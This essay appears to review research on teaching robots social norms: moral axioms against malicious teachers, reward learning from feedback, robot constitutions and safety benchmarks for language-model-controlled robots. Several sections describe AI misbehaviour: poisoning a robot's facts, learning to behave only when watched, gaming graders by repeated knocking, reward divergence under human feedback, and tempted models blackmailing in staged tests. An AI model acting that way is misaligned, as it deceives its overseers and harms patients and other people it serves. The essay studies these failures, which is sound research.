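The results also suggest that the kind of room may be too broad a context. Pepper's final table has 24 entries, six of which show mixed answers. With three questions in each of ten places, Pepper could receive at most 30 answers, just enough for two in each mixed entry and one in each of the other 18. So whenever Pepper repeated a question in a second room of the same kind, it must have received the opposite answer. The experimenter gave the answers, drawing on earlier studies of norms, so the disagreement may not reflect real differences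 between the rooms. But real libraries do differ, and one may have a silent reading room while another has a café.

Ayub and Wagner did not have the robot act on the norms, leaving that to future work, so their experiment shows that a robot can collect permissions room by room, but not that it would behave better as a result.

### What if the teacher is wrong or malicious?

Ayub and Wagner assume that the teacher's answers are correct. The other two systems also accept what people tell them. In a video by Tan and colleagues, a second user tells Baxter to throw away an object that belongs to the first, and the robot refuses. The second user then claims that the object is his alone and repeats the command, and the robot throws it away. The 2021 program counts sentences rather than speakers, so if a nurse says once that the robot should not do something and a visitor says twice that it should,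 the visitor's version passes the threshold and overrules the nurse's.

Counting each speaker once would fix that particular fault, but it wouldn't help if most of the teachers were wrong. Olson and Forbus acknowledged in 2021 that their program could not criticise what it learnt, so it would pick up racial stereotypes as readily as table manners. Their later paper, Olson and Forbus (2023), *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms*, limits what anybody can teach it. The program starts with five moral axioms, which teachers cannot change:

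- do not harm an agent (a category that includes animals);
- do not hinder anyone's freedom;
- do not be unfair;
- do not hinder access to resources;
- help others.

When the program has to judge an action, it first tries to derive a verdict from the axioms and its knowledge of the world. It relies on its teachers only if it can't derive one. If doing y always involves doing x, and x is impermissible, then y is impermissible too. For example, kicking a dog harms the dog, a dog is an agent, and harming an agent is impermissible. The program therefore judges kicking a dog impermissible, however many people have told it otherwise.

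To test this, Olson and Forbus borrowed a method from research on moral development, in which psychologists ask people whether an act would be all right if an authority permitted it. People usually say that a teacher could allow pupils to call her by her first name, but could not make it acceptable to hit someone. The researchers collected descriptions of 109 acts from such studies and reversed all the verdicts to create an "Inverted World", in which eating with your fingers and hitting people are both obligatory. They taught these verdicts to two versions of the program, one with the axioms and one without. A good learner should accept the new rule about eating but reject the one about hitting.

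| Type of norm | Correct with axioms | Correct without axioms |
|---|---|---|
| Moral prohibitions | 27 of 27 | 0 of 27 |
| Moral obligations | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Conventions | 74 of 75 | 75 of 75 |

The axioms blocked all the false teaching about prohibitions and hardly interfered with conventions. The program wrongly rejected only one convention, about talking back to a teacher, which it had linked to harm.

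The program failed on obligations because a general duty, unlike a general ban, doesn't apply to every specific action of its kind. A ban on harm covers kicking because every kick is a harm, but a duty to help doesn't require sharing food, since one could help in another way. The program therefore couldn't reject the lesson that one should not help an injured person. This is a serious gap for a hospital, where a robot that ignores a patient on the floor may do as much damage as one that pushes him over. Olson and Forbus suggest making the duties more specific. A hospital could add "call a nurse when a patient has fallen", but it would need a separate duty for each emergency it could think of.

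The perfect score on prohibitions also needs some qualification, because when the original studies disagreed about whether an act was a moral matter or a convention, the researchers chose the label that fitted their axioms. They also added any concepts that the axioms needed but the knowledge base lacked. The experiment therefore shows that the program can apply an axiom to a particular case when it has the necessary knowledge, but not that the five axioms cover everything people consider immoral.

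The false teachers in the experiment reversed verdicts but did not change the facts. Someone who wanted to corrupt the robot could leave the ban on harm in place and teach it that patients who complain of pain are usually pretending. The robot would keep the axiom but no longer apply it to withholding painkillers. A hospital would therefore have to control who may change the robot's facts as carefully as who may change its rules.

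### Who justifies the axioms?

*A Formal Theory of Norms* (Olson, 2025) defends the use of axioms with an argument about luck. In its example, Gullible Joe believes whatever his friends tell him, and they tell him as a joke that the moon is made of cheese. Even if this were true, Joe wouldn't have known it, because he would have believed them either way. A robot that learns norms only from people is in the same position. It may have learnt that harming others is wrong, but with different teachers it would have learnt the reverse. Joe could check his belief by examining the moon, but no sensor can detect whether an action is wrong. Olson therefore concludes that the robot has to start with some moral principles.

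An obvious objection is that the axioms also came from people. Programmers with different views would have given the robot different axioms, so its morals still depend on luck, though now on who programmed it rather than who taught it. Olson replies that a few very abstract principles depend less on any one society than thousands of specific verdicts do. He would also have the programmers choose the principles behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", as if they didn't know what their own position in society would be. He admits that he may have "parried" the objection without disarming it. His argument also assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anybody believes, which many philosophers reject.

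A hospital can use the axioms without settling that question. Most people agree that a robot shouldn't harm patients, whether or not they think this is objectively true, and there are good practical reasons not to let a passing visitor change the rule. But agreement on the axiom can hide disagreement about what counts as harm. The 2023 paper mentions a Brahman belief that eating chicken after a funeral is wrong because it harms a soul in the afterlife. Olson and Forbus want their program to reject this as a moral prohibition, though it could still learn it as a convention. Yet the believer accepts the axiom against harm and differs from the program's assumptions about souls. So whoever writes the robot's facts about the world also decides some of its ethics, and patients may not notice because nobody has labelled those facts as moral.

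The axioms can also conflict. A surgeon with a duty to cure a patient may have to cut him, which the ban on harm seems to forbid. Olson and Forbus think it is useful that their program would detect this contradiction, because the dilemma is real, and they suggest resolving it by comparing degrees of harm. Olson later suggests that the axioms might provide reasons for and against an action, with a human making the final judgement. This is more sensible than having a robot refuse to assist with injections, but it is a weaker safeguard because a person must be available whenever the robot has to decide.

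### The price of readable rules

The main advantage of all these systems is that people can inspect the norms. A nurse who reads the frame "patient's room, talking loudly, optional" can see that it is wrong and change one slot. She can also find the sentence it came from and ask the speaker what they meant.

But the parser has to put the rule into the frame correctly. Olson tested a newer version on 105 sentences, 50 of which stated a norm. It detected 48 of the 50 and represented the meaning of all 48 correctly, but it also wrongly found norms in two of the other 55. To get these results, he had to set scores by hand so that the parser would favour some meanings over others. For example, NextKB distinguishes between eating and having a meal, and without the scores the parser sometimes chose the wrong one. The test sentences were also short and simple.

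Olson notes that the program would ignore the name in "Karli should not eat in the library" and apply the rule to everyone. This would be alarming in a hospital, where if a nurse said "Ms Jones must not drink this morning", the robot would presumably stop offering water to the whole ward. Anyone who read the frame would notice the mistake, but after a few months there might be thousands of frames, too many for a busy nurse to read. It would help if the robot repeated each new rule back in plain words before storing it, as Pepper did with the names of rooms.

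A robot can't apply a rule reliably if it doesn't recognise when the rule applies. Pepper misidentified the kind of room in two of ten places. Olson's parser detected 48 of 50 norms, or 96%. If a robot understood 96% of its instructions and recognised 80% of its surroundings, it would have the right rule for the right place about 77% of the time. This is a rough illustration, because the figures come from different systems and the errors might not be independent. It suggests that better cameras could help a robot follow norms more than better logic would.

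The robot's concepts also limit which situations a norm can cover. In 2023, Olson and Forbus still listed as future work extending a learnt norm from one context to another, such as from not smoking in a house to not smoking in a coffee shop. A robot with a norm for a "room with a closed door" would therefore have no rule for a bed behind a curtain until somebody changed the context to "enclosed space". That change would work only if the knowledge base contained that concept and the robot could use its cameras to recognise a drawn curtain as an example of it.

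## How do instructions and grades become a reward the robot pursues?

People can also store norms as numbers in a reward function, rather than as frames the robot looks up. The function penalizes some places and actions more than others, and the robot chooses accordingly. Few nurses could say whether the penalty for entering a room unannounced should be 5 points or 50, so researchers at Brown University have tried to let the robot estimate the numbers from its teacher's instructions and grades.

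### One estimate from two kinds of teaching

*Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) describes a learner that keeps a running estimate of the reward function, R(φ(s); w). Here s is the learner's state, φ(s) lists that state's features, such as the type of room, and w is the set of weights that determine how much each feature is worth.

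After every response from the teacher, the learner adjusts w and works out a new policy. It calculates Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect in the long run after taking action a in state s, and then gives each action a probability:

π(a|s; w) = e^Q(s, a) / (the sum of e^Q(s, b) over every available action b)

The best action gets the highest probability, but the others keep some chance.

An instruction names the action a_f that the learner should take in state s. The learner stores all such pairs in a memory, B, and looks for the weights that make the instructed actions most likely:

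L(w) = the product of π(a_f|s; w) over all pairs in B

A grade is a number, f, that the teacher gives to the action a that the learner actually took. The learner tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

loss = −f × log π(a|s; w)

A positive grade makes the action more likely next time and a negative grade makes it less likely. The logarithm of the instruction formula is a sum of terms log π(a_f|s; w), so an instruction changes the weights exactly as a grade of +1 would if the learner had taken the instructed action. Instructions and grades adjust the same weights, so a teacher who mixes them, as most people do, still produces a single reward function.

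A simplified, hypothetical example shows how one instruction changes the estimate. A hospital robot can cross a patient's room or take a detour, and it considers two hypotheses equally likely. Suppose a teacher recommends each route with probability proportional to e raised to the route's return (total reward).

| Hypothesis | Return for crossing | Return for the detour | Probability that the teacher says "go round" |
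|---|---|---|---|
| 1: crossing costs 5 | −5 | −1 | e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻⁵) = 0.982 |
| 2: crossing is free | 0 | −1 | e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁰) = 0.269 |

When the teacher says "go round", the probability of hypothesis 1 rises, by Bayes' theorem, from 0.50 to 0.982 / (0.982 + 0.269), or about 0.79. If she says it again, the probability rises to 0.93.

Hsiung and colleagues' program adjusts the weights a little after each response, rather than comparing a few fixed hypotheses. If the robot in the same example starts by assuming that crossing has zero cost, and moves the cost by the full slope of the formula each time, "Go round" raises the cost by 0.73 and a grade of −1 for crossing raises it by 0.27. Once the cost has reached 5, the instruction adds only 0.02, but the bad grade adds 0.98. So instructions change the cost most while the robot is usually wrong, and criticism changes it most when a robot that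 is usually right makes a mistake, which happens to suit a nurse who explains first and grades later.

### Fifty cells and five colours

Hsiung and colleagues tested the method in a 5-by-10 grid where each cell had one of five colours. The learner had to work out what each colour was worth to reach the goal without entering cells of a prohibited colour. The prohibited cells represented rooms that the robot must not enter.

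The teachers were also programs. One always named the best action, and five gave only grades, each calculated differently. The most successful grader judged only the latest step. It compared the step with the best possible one, took off extra for entering a prohibited cell, and assumed that the learner would act perfectly from then on. A less successful grader judged each step by its long-term consequences, given the learner's current policy.

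The results depended on the learner's discount factor, γ, which sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away keeps 35% of its value, and with γ = 0.1 it keeps practically none. Averaged over 50 runs, the pattern was:

| Teacher | Learner with high γ | Learner with low γ |
|---|---|---|
| Grades the long-term consequences of the current policy | reached the goal but broke many norms | broke few norms but hardly ever reached the goal |
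| Grades only the latest step | reached the goal and broke few norms | broke few norms but reached the goal less often |

Hsiung and colleagues attribute the first row to a misunderstanding in which the teacher grades where the behaviour is leading, but the learner takes the grade as a judgement of the step it has just taken. A nurse could cause the same confusion by saying "good" when the robot finally heads for the right ward, if it is cutting through a patient's room at the time. The robot could take the praise as approval for going through the room.

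The researchers also combined the better grader with instructions in different proportions. More instruction tended to reduce violations and more grading tended to increase goal success, but the effect was modest. A mixture of 70% instruction and 30% grading seemed the best compromise.

In their fuller paper from the same year, *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback*, the group let teachers comment on whole rooms instead of single steps. A teacher could show which rooms were acceptable to pass through without directing the robot's route inside them. The robot then learnt faster and performed better, presumably because a comment about a room covers every step it might take there.

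A comment about a room also gives the robot information it can use on other routes. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes instructions, which tell a learner about the policy the teacher wants, from descriptions, which tell it about the reward function. It finds that instructions work better when the learner has little autonomy. A nurse who stays beside the robot can say "turn left here", but if she is about to leave it alone for the night, "patients' rooms are off limits" is probably more useful.

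This grid is much simpler than a hospital ward. The designers had already told the learner that colour was the feature that mattered, whereas on a ward, finding the relevant features is much of the problem. A prohibited colour was always prohibited, so the learner never had to make an exception, as a robot on a ward might for a patient who had fallen. The simulated teachers also knew the best route from every cell. Hsiung and colleagues leave human teachers, norms that depend on context and disagreements between people to future work. Their experiment shows that one program can learn from both kinds of feedback, but it provides little evidence about whether a reward function can represent a hospital's norms.

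### Can a reward represent a norm?

In *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) of Tufts University criticise inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches somebody behave and infers the reward function that would explain the behaviour. The Brown group treats instructions similarly, looking for a reward function that makes a teacher's chosen actions likely.

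Part of the objection is that a program that only matches behaviour does not capture the reasons for it. If a patient is in pain, one carer may call a nurse while another holds the patient's hand. Both actions can serve the same norm, but the program cannot represent what they have in common. It also cannot explain which norm it was following or what it would have done in other circumstances. Malle and colleagues, three of whom co-authored the Brown algorithm, cite the Tufts paper and add that an ordinary reward function does not separate a community's norms from one person's preferences.

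The other part is mathematical and concerns norms that depend on the past. Arnold and colleagues use an abstract world with three states, which could be a pharmacy, a ward and the corridor between them. A robot that has come from the pharmacy must go on to the ward, but one that has come from the ward must not turn back. An ordinary reward function depends only on the present state, the action and the next state. For any such function, some fixed policy earns the maximum reward, but a fixed policy treats every visit to the corridor alike, wherever the robot came from. A robot that always turned towards the ward would keep going back there. No fixed policy can do better than choosing a direction at random, which would be wrong half the time.

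Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, tried to show the same problem using a simulated care robot. The robot was supposed to give care if the patient's last signal gave consent and withhold care if that signal withdrew it. In each of 500 trials, a program inferred a reward function from 30 correct demonstrations. The robot using that function did the wrong thing in 30% to 70% of its steps.

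The robot in this example could follow the norm, although Kasenberg and colleagues argue that it cannot because its present state leaves out the patient's last signal. The state does include whether the robot gave care a moment ago, so the robot could follow the norm perfectly by starting care when the patient consents, stopping when the patient withdraws consent, and otherwise repeating its last action. The program probably failed because it scored only states. Signals in this world arrive at random, so that kind of scoring makes the same action best everywhere, and the robot either always gives care or never does. Rewarding combinations of state and action would have solved the problem here, but the corridor example has no such workaround.

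The best reply to the corridor example is that an ordinary reward function is enough if the robot's state includes a memory of the last room it visited. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no reward function that depends only on the present state, but *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) supports this reply by pointing out that constructing the states differently can resolve such a counterexample.

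Kasenberg and colleagues argue that nobody knows in advance which parts of the past a norm will make relevant, and that a designer who did know would practically have the norm already. Recording everything wouldn't help, because the robot would never be in the same state twice and couldn't apply what it had learnt. They concede that a program could learn what to remember along with the reward. One candidate is a "reward machine", which tracks a task's stage and changes the rewards to match.

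The mathematical argument therefore rules out only rewards without a suitable memory. The argument about reasons is harder to answer, because a better memory would not help the robot understand why it should knock.

### Adding explicit rules

Arnold and colleagues propose keeping reinforcement learning but adding rules, written in logic, about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden. The robot first finds the actions that satisfy the rules as far as possible, then chooses among them for the highest reward. In their example, a robot in a small grid can reach either of two goals, and a rule forbids the nearer one. The robot goes to the other goal, even if the forbidden one has a higher reward.

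Scheutz and Little, in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, have since tried to derive the rules from observation. Their program watches shoppers in a simulated supermarket. If it sees only one action in a state, it treats that action as obligatory. If it sees several, it permits them all, and it forbids any action it has not seen. In a task where the shopper had to fetch a basket, the program had a single obligatory action in 278 of 349 locations. It succeeded almost every time from the start, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner took about 1,500 attempts to perform well.

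Scheutz and Little also report that the rule learner broke no norms, while a reinforcement learner sometimes broke more than 50 in one attempt early in its training on a full shopping list. This comparison overstates the rule learner's advantage, because its demonstrations came from reinforcement learners that had already finished training, with a penalty of 50 points per violation in the basket task. The rule learner avoided the early mistakes because those reinforcement learners had already made them during their own training.

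The program also has trouble distinguishing norms from habits. It compared two shopping trips and inferred four general obligations: to have a basket, put something in it, pay and leave. Only the obligation to pay corresponds to one of the twelve kinds of norm violation the simulator checks for, which include shoplifting and blocking the exit. The researchers acknowledge that an action their program labels obligatory may just be the best one available. They also expect the rules to work poorly in a shop with a different layout. The method also assumes that every action has its intended result.

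A larger recent experiment also supports making norms explicit. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a driver approach the same crossing and adjust their speeds. The researchers compared successful and unsuccessful encounters from a total of 3,456 and found three principles: the outcome should become predictable early, one player should claim priority while the other yields, and the player with the advantage should usually go first. Artificial players that followed these principles scored nearly four times as much with human partners as a baseline strategy did, and 43% more than two humans playing together.

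The gain is impressive, but a principle that scores well isn't necessarily a norm. In a collision, the pedestrian lost 150 points and the driver 100. Even when both started from equivalent positions, the driver was more likely to go first, and Yang and colleagues count respecting this advantage as part of good coordination. Many people would say the driver should give way because the pedestrian is more vulnerable. The game recorded what players did to avoid losing points, not what they demanded of one another, and writing the pattern down as a principle did not correct for that.

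### When a norm has a price

Arnold and colleagues also imagine a shop where a trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to a robot. Buying it leaves the robot 30 points better off. Stealing it brings 60 points, minus a penalty of 100 if the robot is caught. Stealing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of getting caught is below 30%. Raising the penalty to 10,000 would lower that threshold to 0.3% but not eliminate it. A second robot that inferred its reward function by watching the first would also learn to steal.

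The designer meant the penalty to enforce a prohibition, but it only lowers the robot's total reward, so a large enough benefit can outweigh it. In the Brown experiment, when the teacher graded long-term consequences, farsighted learners made the same kind of trade-off and crossed prohibited cells to reach the goal.

Giving norms numbers can still be useful, because rules can conflict and a robot then needs some way to choose between them. The Tufts group's earlier method gave each rule a weight and minimised the total weight of the rules broken. It compares norms only with other norms, so no reward for reaching the goal, however large, can justify breaking one. The planner that Malle and colleagues propose treats efficiency as one more norm, so it can break another norm for the sake of efficiency, but people from the community decide how much weight efficiency gets relative to the other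 norms.

Another option is to let people adjust the balance between norms while the robot learns. *MORAL* presents a method that learns from varied demonstrations of social norms, considers a range of possible weights for them and tunes the weights through interaction. The method worked in two simulated tasks with conflicting norms, one involving deliveries and the other an emergency, but it requires someone to notice when the balance is wrong.

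A robot that recognises a norm must still balance it against its goal. *NormAct* (2026) tests programs that plan a robot's actions in everyday scenes where nobody states the norm. In tasks such as washing used dishes, the planners achieved the ordinary goal more than 60% of the time and complied with the norm 0.0% of the time. Hints that described the relevant evidence in the scene left fewer failures to infer the norm than another kind of hint (12.2% against 30.4%), but more errors in reconciling the norm with the goal (26.4% against 15.8%).

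### Learning to please the grader

The robot in the shop also learns that theft is penalised only when somebody notices. A nurse could teach a robot on a ward the same lesson by marking down only the intrusions she sees. If the robot's features include whether staff are nearby, the reward function that best fits her grades may put a high penalty on entering unannounced when she is watching and no penalty otherwise.

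A robot that treated grades as points to collect could cheat in an even simpler way. If it earned a point for each polite knock, it could knock twenty times to collect more points. Hsiung and colleagues' learner is less vulnerable to this because it uses grades as evidence about which actions are appropriate instead of adding them up. But it still learns whatever the grades imply, including the grader's mistakes.

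A grader who watches closely may also reward the wrong thing. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) trained a driving agent using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which one program learns to predict people's ratings and a second, here the driving agent, learns to earn high predictions. One version of the agent was supposed to follow utilitarian ethics, which judges an action by its overall consequences, but the raters rewarded apparent heroism. After a certain point, the predicted rating levelled off while the agent's results by the utilitarian standard kept getting worse.

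The paper attributes the divergence to "human preference noise", but it also describes the raters as teaching a coherent objective that was wrong. These explanations do not fit together well, because more raters should help if the problem was noise but would reinforce the mistake if people consistently admire heroic driving. It is also possible that the raters were right and the utilitarian standard was too narrow. The experiment cannot settle that, because the researchers chose the standard they measured the agent against.

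A hospital robot may earn higher grades for good manners than for good care, because manners are easier to see. A robot that apologises warmly each time it wakes a patient may get better grades than one that lets the patient sleep and comes back later. The hospital could check for this by comparing the grades with something the grader did not see, such as patients' reports of how often the robot woke them.

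*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes an agent that learns moral reasons from a judge's feedback, such as a reason not to push people off a bridge. The reward function that trained it to act on this reason was still written by hand and penalised only direct violations. The paper proposes learning that function from the judge's feedback as well, so that the agent's reasoning and behaviour would have the same source. This would make them more consistent but also give them the same blind spots. If the judge never noticed that the robot woke patients, neither its behaviour nor its stated reasons would reveal the problem.

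## What changes when a language model controls the robot?

In that last proposal, the agent's moral reasons came from one judge's feedback. A robot that runs on a large language model starts with many other sources, because the model has learnt from an enormous amount of human writing. That writing almost certainly includes nursing manuals, etiquette columns and patients' complaints about being woken at night. Even before any classroom-style training, the model will probably say yes if a nurse asks whether a robot should knock before entering a patient's room.

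A robot controlled by a language model starts with many norms already learned from text, unlike Turing's child machine, which was to begin like a notebook with many blank pages. Its teacher has less need to supply norms from scratch, but she still has to select the ones that apply on her ward, correct the ones the model has learned wrongly, and connect them to what the robot sees. For example, a model may be able to write a good essay on privacy and still fail to recognise that the curtain in front of its camera has been closed to give a patient privacy.

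### From a request to a movement

Google DeepMind's current robots divide the work between two models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that observes the room, talks to people and works out the steps of a task. The planner is a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and replies in text. The second model, Gemini Robotics 2, is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands.

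Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, explain how the two connect. Developers declare the action model as a "tool" that the planner can call, along with other tools such as navigation software or a web search. If a nurse asked such a robot to take Ms Jones her tablets, it would work roughly like this:

1. The planner receives the request and a live video of the ward.
2. It breaks the task into steps, such as fetching the tablets, going to the room, knocking and putting the cup on the bedside table.
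3. For each step it calls a tool, such as the navigation software for the corridor and the action model for the cup.
4. It watches the video to judge whether the step is complete, then moves on or tries again.

The robot can break a norm at any of these points. The planner might leave out the knock, or include it and then misjudge whether Ms Jones has answered. Even with a perfect plan, the action model might push her glasses off the table to make room for the cup, and training the planner to follow norms better would not fix that.

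The planner still has difficulty judging progress. Hansen and Xu report that it assigned video frames to the correct one of five task stages 57.4% of the time. It was much better at finding the moment when something happened, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second.

### A constitution for robots

The most direct way to tell a language model what the robot may do is to write it down. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind developed "robot constitutions", lists of rules in ordinary language that a model uses to judge whether the robot should carry out an action. They adapted the idea from Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model checks behaviour against written principles.

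People can write a constitution, but the researchers also had models generate rules from real-world data. A second automatic process then amends the rules to add nuance. For example, a report of a burn might lead to the rule "never hand anyone a hot drink", which would stop a hospital robot from serving tea. An amendment could limit the rule to people who cannot hold a cup safely.

To compare constitutions, the researchers built the ASIMOV benchmark from images of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. It contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions. A model's alignment rate is how often its verdicts agree with people's judgements of what is desirable and safe. The best generated constitution produced a rate of 84.3%, higher than the rates with a human-written constitution or none.

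At that rate, the model still gets about one case in six wrong. Its error rate on a ward may be lower, because the benchmark concentrates on risky situations and most deliveries of tablets are uneventful. More surprisingly, the generated rules beat the human-written ones. This slightly weakens the case for having nurses and patients write the list, although the generated rules may have had an advantage if they came from the same kinds of data as the questions. The score is also averaged over hundreds of thousands of situations, so it is weak evidence of which rules suit one ward.

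Sermanet and colleagues say one advantage of generated constitutions is that people can read and modify them. A patients' representative could remove a bad rule whether a person or a model wrote it. This works best if the document is short. The researchers compared constitutions of different lengths, which involve a trade-off between general and specific rules.

### Knowing a rule and applying it to a picture

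The successor, ASIMOV-2.0, covers more of what a robot has to do. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models of September 2025 on written scenarios, videos and images. In one written scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury in a written scenario | 92.3% correct, averaged over three leading models |
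| Judge whether the risk is highly severe | 88.7% correct, averaged over the same models |
| Judge how an action would change the risk | 74% correct for the top models |
| Judge the severity of injury after the action | 66% correct for the top models |
| Obey a stated physical rule when pointing at objects in an image | rule broken in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models did best at describing danger and worst at acting on a rule. They also recognised risks less well in videos than in text, with a gap in accuracy of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact figures are out of date. But the order of difficulty matters for teaching, because a nurse who quizzes a robot in conversation is testing what it does best.

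In the pointing test, the model's instructions include a rule, such as a lifting limit of 10 kg with one arm and 20 kg with two. The user then asks the model to point to the objects it can handle. The model breaks the rule if any point falls inside a box that people have drawn around a forbidden object. Some rules would suit a hospital, such as not picking up objects from the floor, to keep things sterile. One weakness of the score is that a model that pointed at nothing would never break a rule.

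In one example, a model failed despite understanding the danger. The rule forbade touching anything hot from friction, and the image showed a climbing rope that was smoking and glowing orange. The user asked the model to point to the items that met its constraints. In its written reasoning, the model correctly identified the glowing section as the part it must avoid, but it then pointed at that section because it had taken the question as a request for objects that violated the rule. More lessons about heat would not have prevented this mistake, and if the point had told a robot's arm where to reach, the arm would have reached for the hot rope despite the correct reasoning.

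ASIMOV-2.0 mostly concerns physical safety, where people tend to agree about what went wrong. *EgoNormia* (2025) is a benchmark for social norms in physical settings, based on first-person video close to what a robot's own camera would record. Judging such a scene is easier than acting well in it. In the *NormAct* tests, the planners never acted well without a reminder.

### How today's robots use rules

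The July 2026 announcements of Google DeepMind's new robot models describe safety instructions for the planner to follow and safety tools it can call, but they do not mention a constitution. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 does better than its predecessor and other leading models at following such instructions and detecting people nearby. It stops a humanoid robot when someone comes close and lets it resume work only when the area is clear.

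A new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, covers the planner's role as supervisor of the action model. Parada writes that it measures whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person to step in when it is uncertain. This is closer to what a hospital needs than a test of knowledge about injuries. A planner that asks "is Ms Jones ready for me?" can avoid an intrusion it would not have recognised from the video.

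But a hospital may not put the model in charge of a patient's medicine. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses and lists healthcare as an example. The company calls this its safest robotics model but does not claim that it is safe enough for such work.

### Unwanted lessons

The text from which a language model learns courtesies such as knocking also contains a great deal of prejudice. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) tests language models for direct discrimination in robot tasks that include proxemics (how close to come to a person), facial expressions, rescue and help at home. It also assesses whether models respond safely to requests in context, since they can produce violent, dangerous and illegal content.

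The paper cites an earlier demonstration that an existing robotics algorithm identified images of Black people as "human" less often than images of people of other races. It concludes that robots with language models urgently need systematic and routine risk assessments.

A biased robot on a ward might stop a little further from some patients, or show them a sterner expression. No single delivery would look wrong, so a nurse correcting one action at a time could easily miss the pattern. She would have to compare cases, for example by giving the robot the same task for two simulated patients who differ only in race or disability and measuring how far from each one it stops. An instruction in the constitution to treat everyone equally may help, but she would still need to make these comparisons.

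These absorbed habits make selection harder. Malle and colleagues worried that a robot would confuse what people commonly do with what they demand of one another. A language model's training text describes both, and it also includes fiction, sarcasm and arguments in which each side claims to speak for decent people. The model may state a norm accurately in one conversation and its opposite in another, depending on how someone words the question.

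### Saying no

A robot also has to refuse some commands and say something when it does. In *Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully*, Hanson, Briggs and colleagues (2025) asked what people want to hear when a robot refuses a command that is both wrong and physically difficult.

In the study, 97 Americans watched videos in which someone asks Nao, a small humanoid robot, to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup is empty, full of water or full of hot coffee. Each participant saw three of the nine combinations of action and contents. After each request, they watched four possible refusals and chose the best, which gave 291 choices in all.

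| What the robot explained | Times chosen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Why the act would be wrong | 132 | 45% |
| Why it would be wrong, and how likely the robot was to fail | 126 | 43% |
| Nothing beyond "I cannot do that" | 20 | 7% |
| Only how likely the robot was to fail | 13 | 4% |

People wanted the moral reason in almost nine cases out of ten. Giving it seems right for practical reasons too. Suppose a visitor asks a hospital robot to fetch another patient's phone. If the robot says only that it can't reach the phone, the visitor may try to help by moving it closer.

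Hanson and colleagues recommend that robots always give the moral reason for refusing a request and mention their physical limits selectively. Their data give little indication of when to mention those limits, because participants' preferences hardly changed with how wrong or how difficult the request was. Participants rated even the mildest request as fairly wrong (4.7 on a scale of 1 to 7), so the experiment does not cover requests that are merely impolite.

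The robot's replies were scripted, so the results are about what makes a good explanation, not whether language models actually refuse. A script also guarantees that the robot gives the intended reason, whereas a language model generates its own explanation. It may write fluently about patients' dignity even if that had little to do with why the robot refused.

### Rules, examples or reasons?

A teacher who wants to change how such a model behaves can put rules in its instructions, train it further on examples of good behaviour, or train it on the reasons behind the rules. The first option is the easiest. It doesn't change the model's weights, anyone can read the rules, and a nurse could quickly change one. In the ASIMOV results, a written constitution improved the models' judgments, but models given a rule about what they could lift or touch still often pointed at the wrong object.

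Further training on examples changes the model itself. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, reports that robots almost never completed a task safely before training on examples with safety annotations. After training, they completed tasks safely in 7.5% to 29.8% of attempts on average, depending on the model. Trained robots still broke a safety rule along the way in 6% to 21% of the attempts in which they reached their goal.

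More examples of the same kind did not close the gap. Part of the difficulty is that a robot too incompetent to start a task cannot break many rules while doing it. *MANIGUARD* separates how often the robot engages with the task from how often it breaks a rule once engaged. The share of all attempts that end in a violation is the product of the two:

unsafe attempts = engagement × violation rate once engaged

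Suppose an untrained robot engages in 30% of attempts and breaks a rule in half of those, so 15% of all attempts are unsafe. If training doubles its engagement to 60% and it now breaks a rule in 30% of the attempts it engages in, then 18% of all attempts are unsafe. The ward would be slightly more dangerous even though the robot is more careful when it engages. These numbers are invented, but engagement did roughly double in the experiment.

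The same effect appears in *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), which trained a language model to write plans for robots. In Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about stacking blocks, the untrained model violated safety constraints in only 2% of cases, because 98% of its plans failed earlier by attempting steps that were impossible at that point. After training on examples, its safety violations rose to 10%, and after a further round of reinforcement learning they fell to 4%. Showing the model examples and then grading its attempts worked better than showing examples alone, although the model that received both also had more training.

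### Teaching the reasons

Examples of knocking, no matter how many, don't show a robot whether the lesson is about privacy or about doors. Adding the reason for knocking to the examples might make this clear.

The best-controlled test of this idea used a language model without a robot. In *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave, for instance by blackmailing someone. Training the model on responses that simply resisted the temptation reduced its rate of misconduct from 22% to 15%. The researchers then rewrote those responses to include deliberation about the model's values and ethics, while keeping the prompts and final actions the same. Training on the rewritten responses reduced the rate from 22% to 3%.

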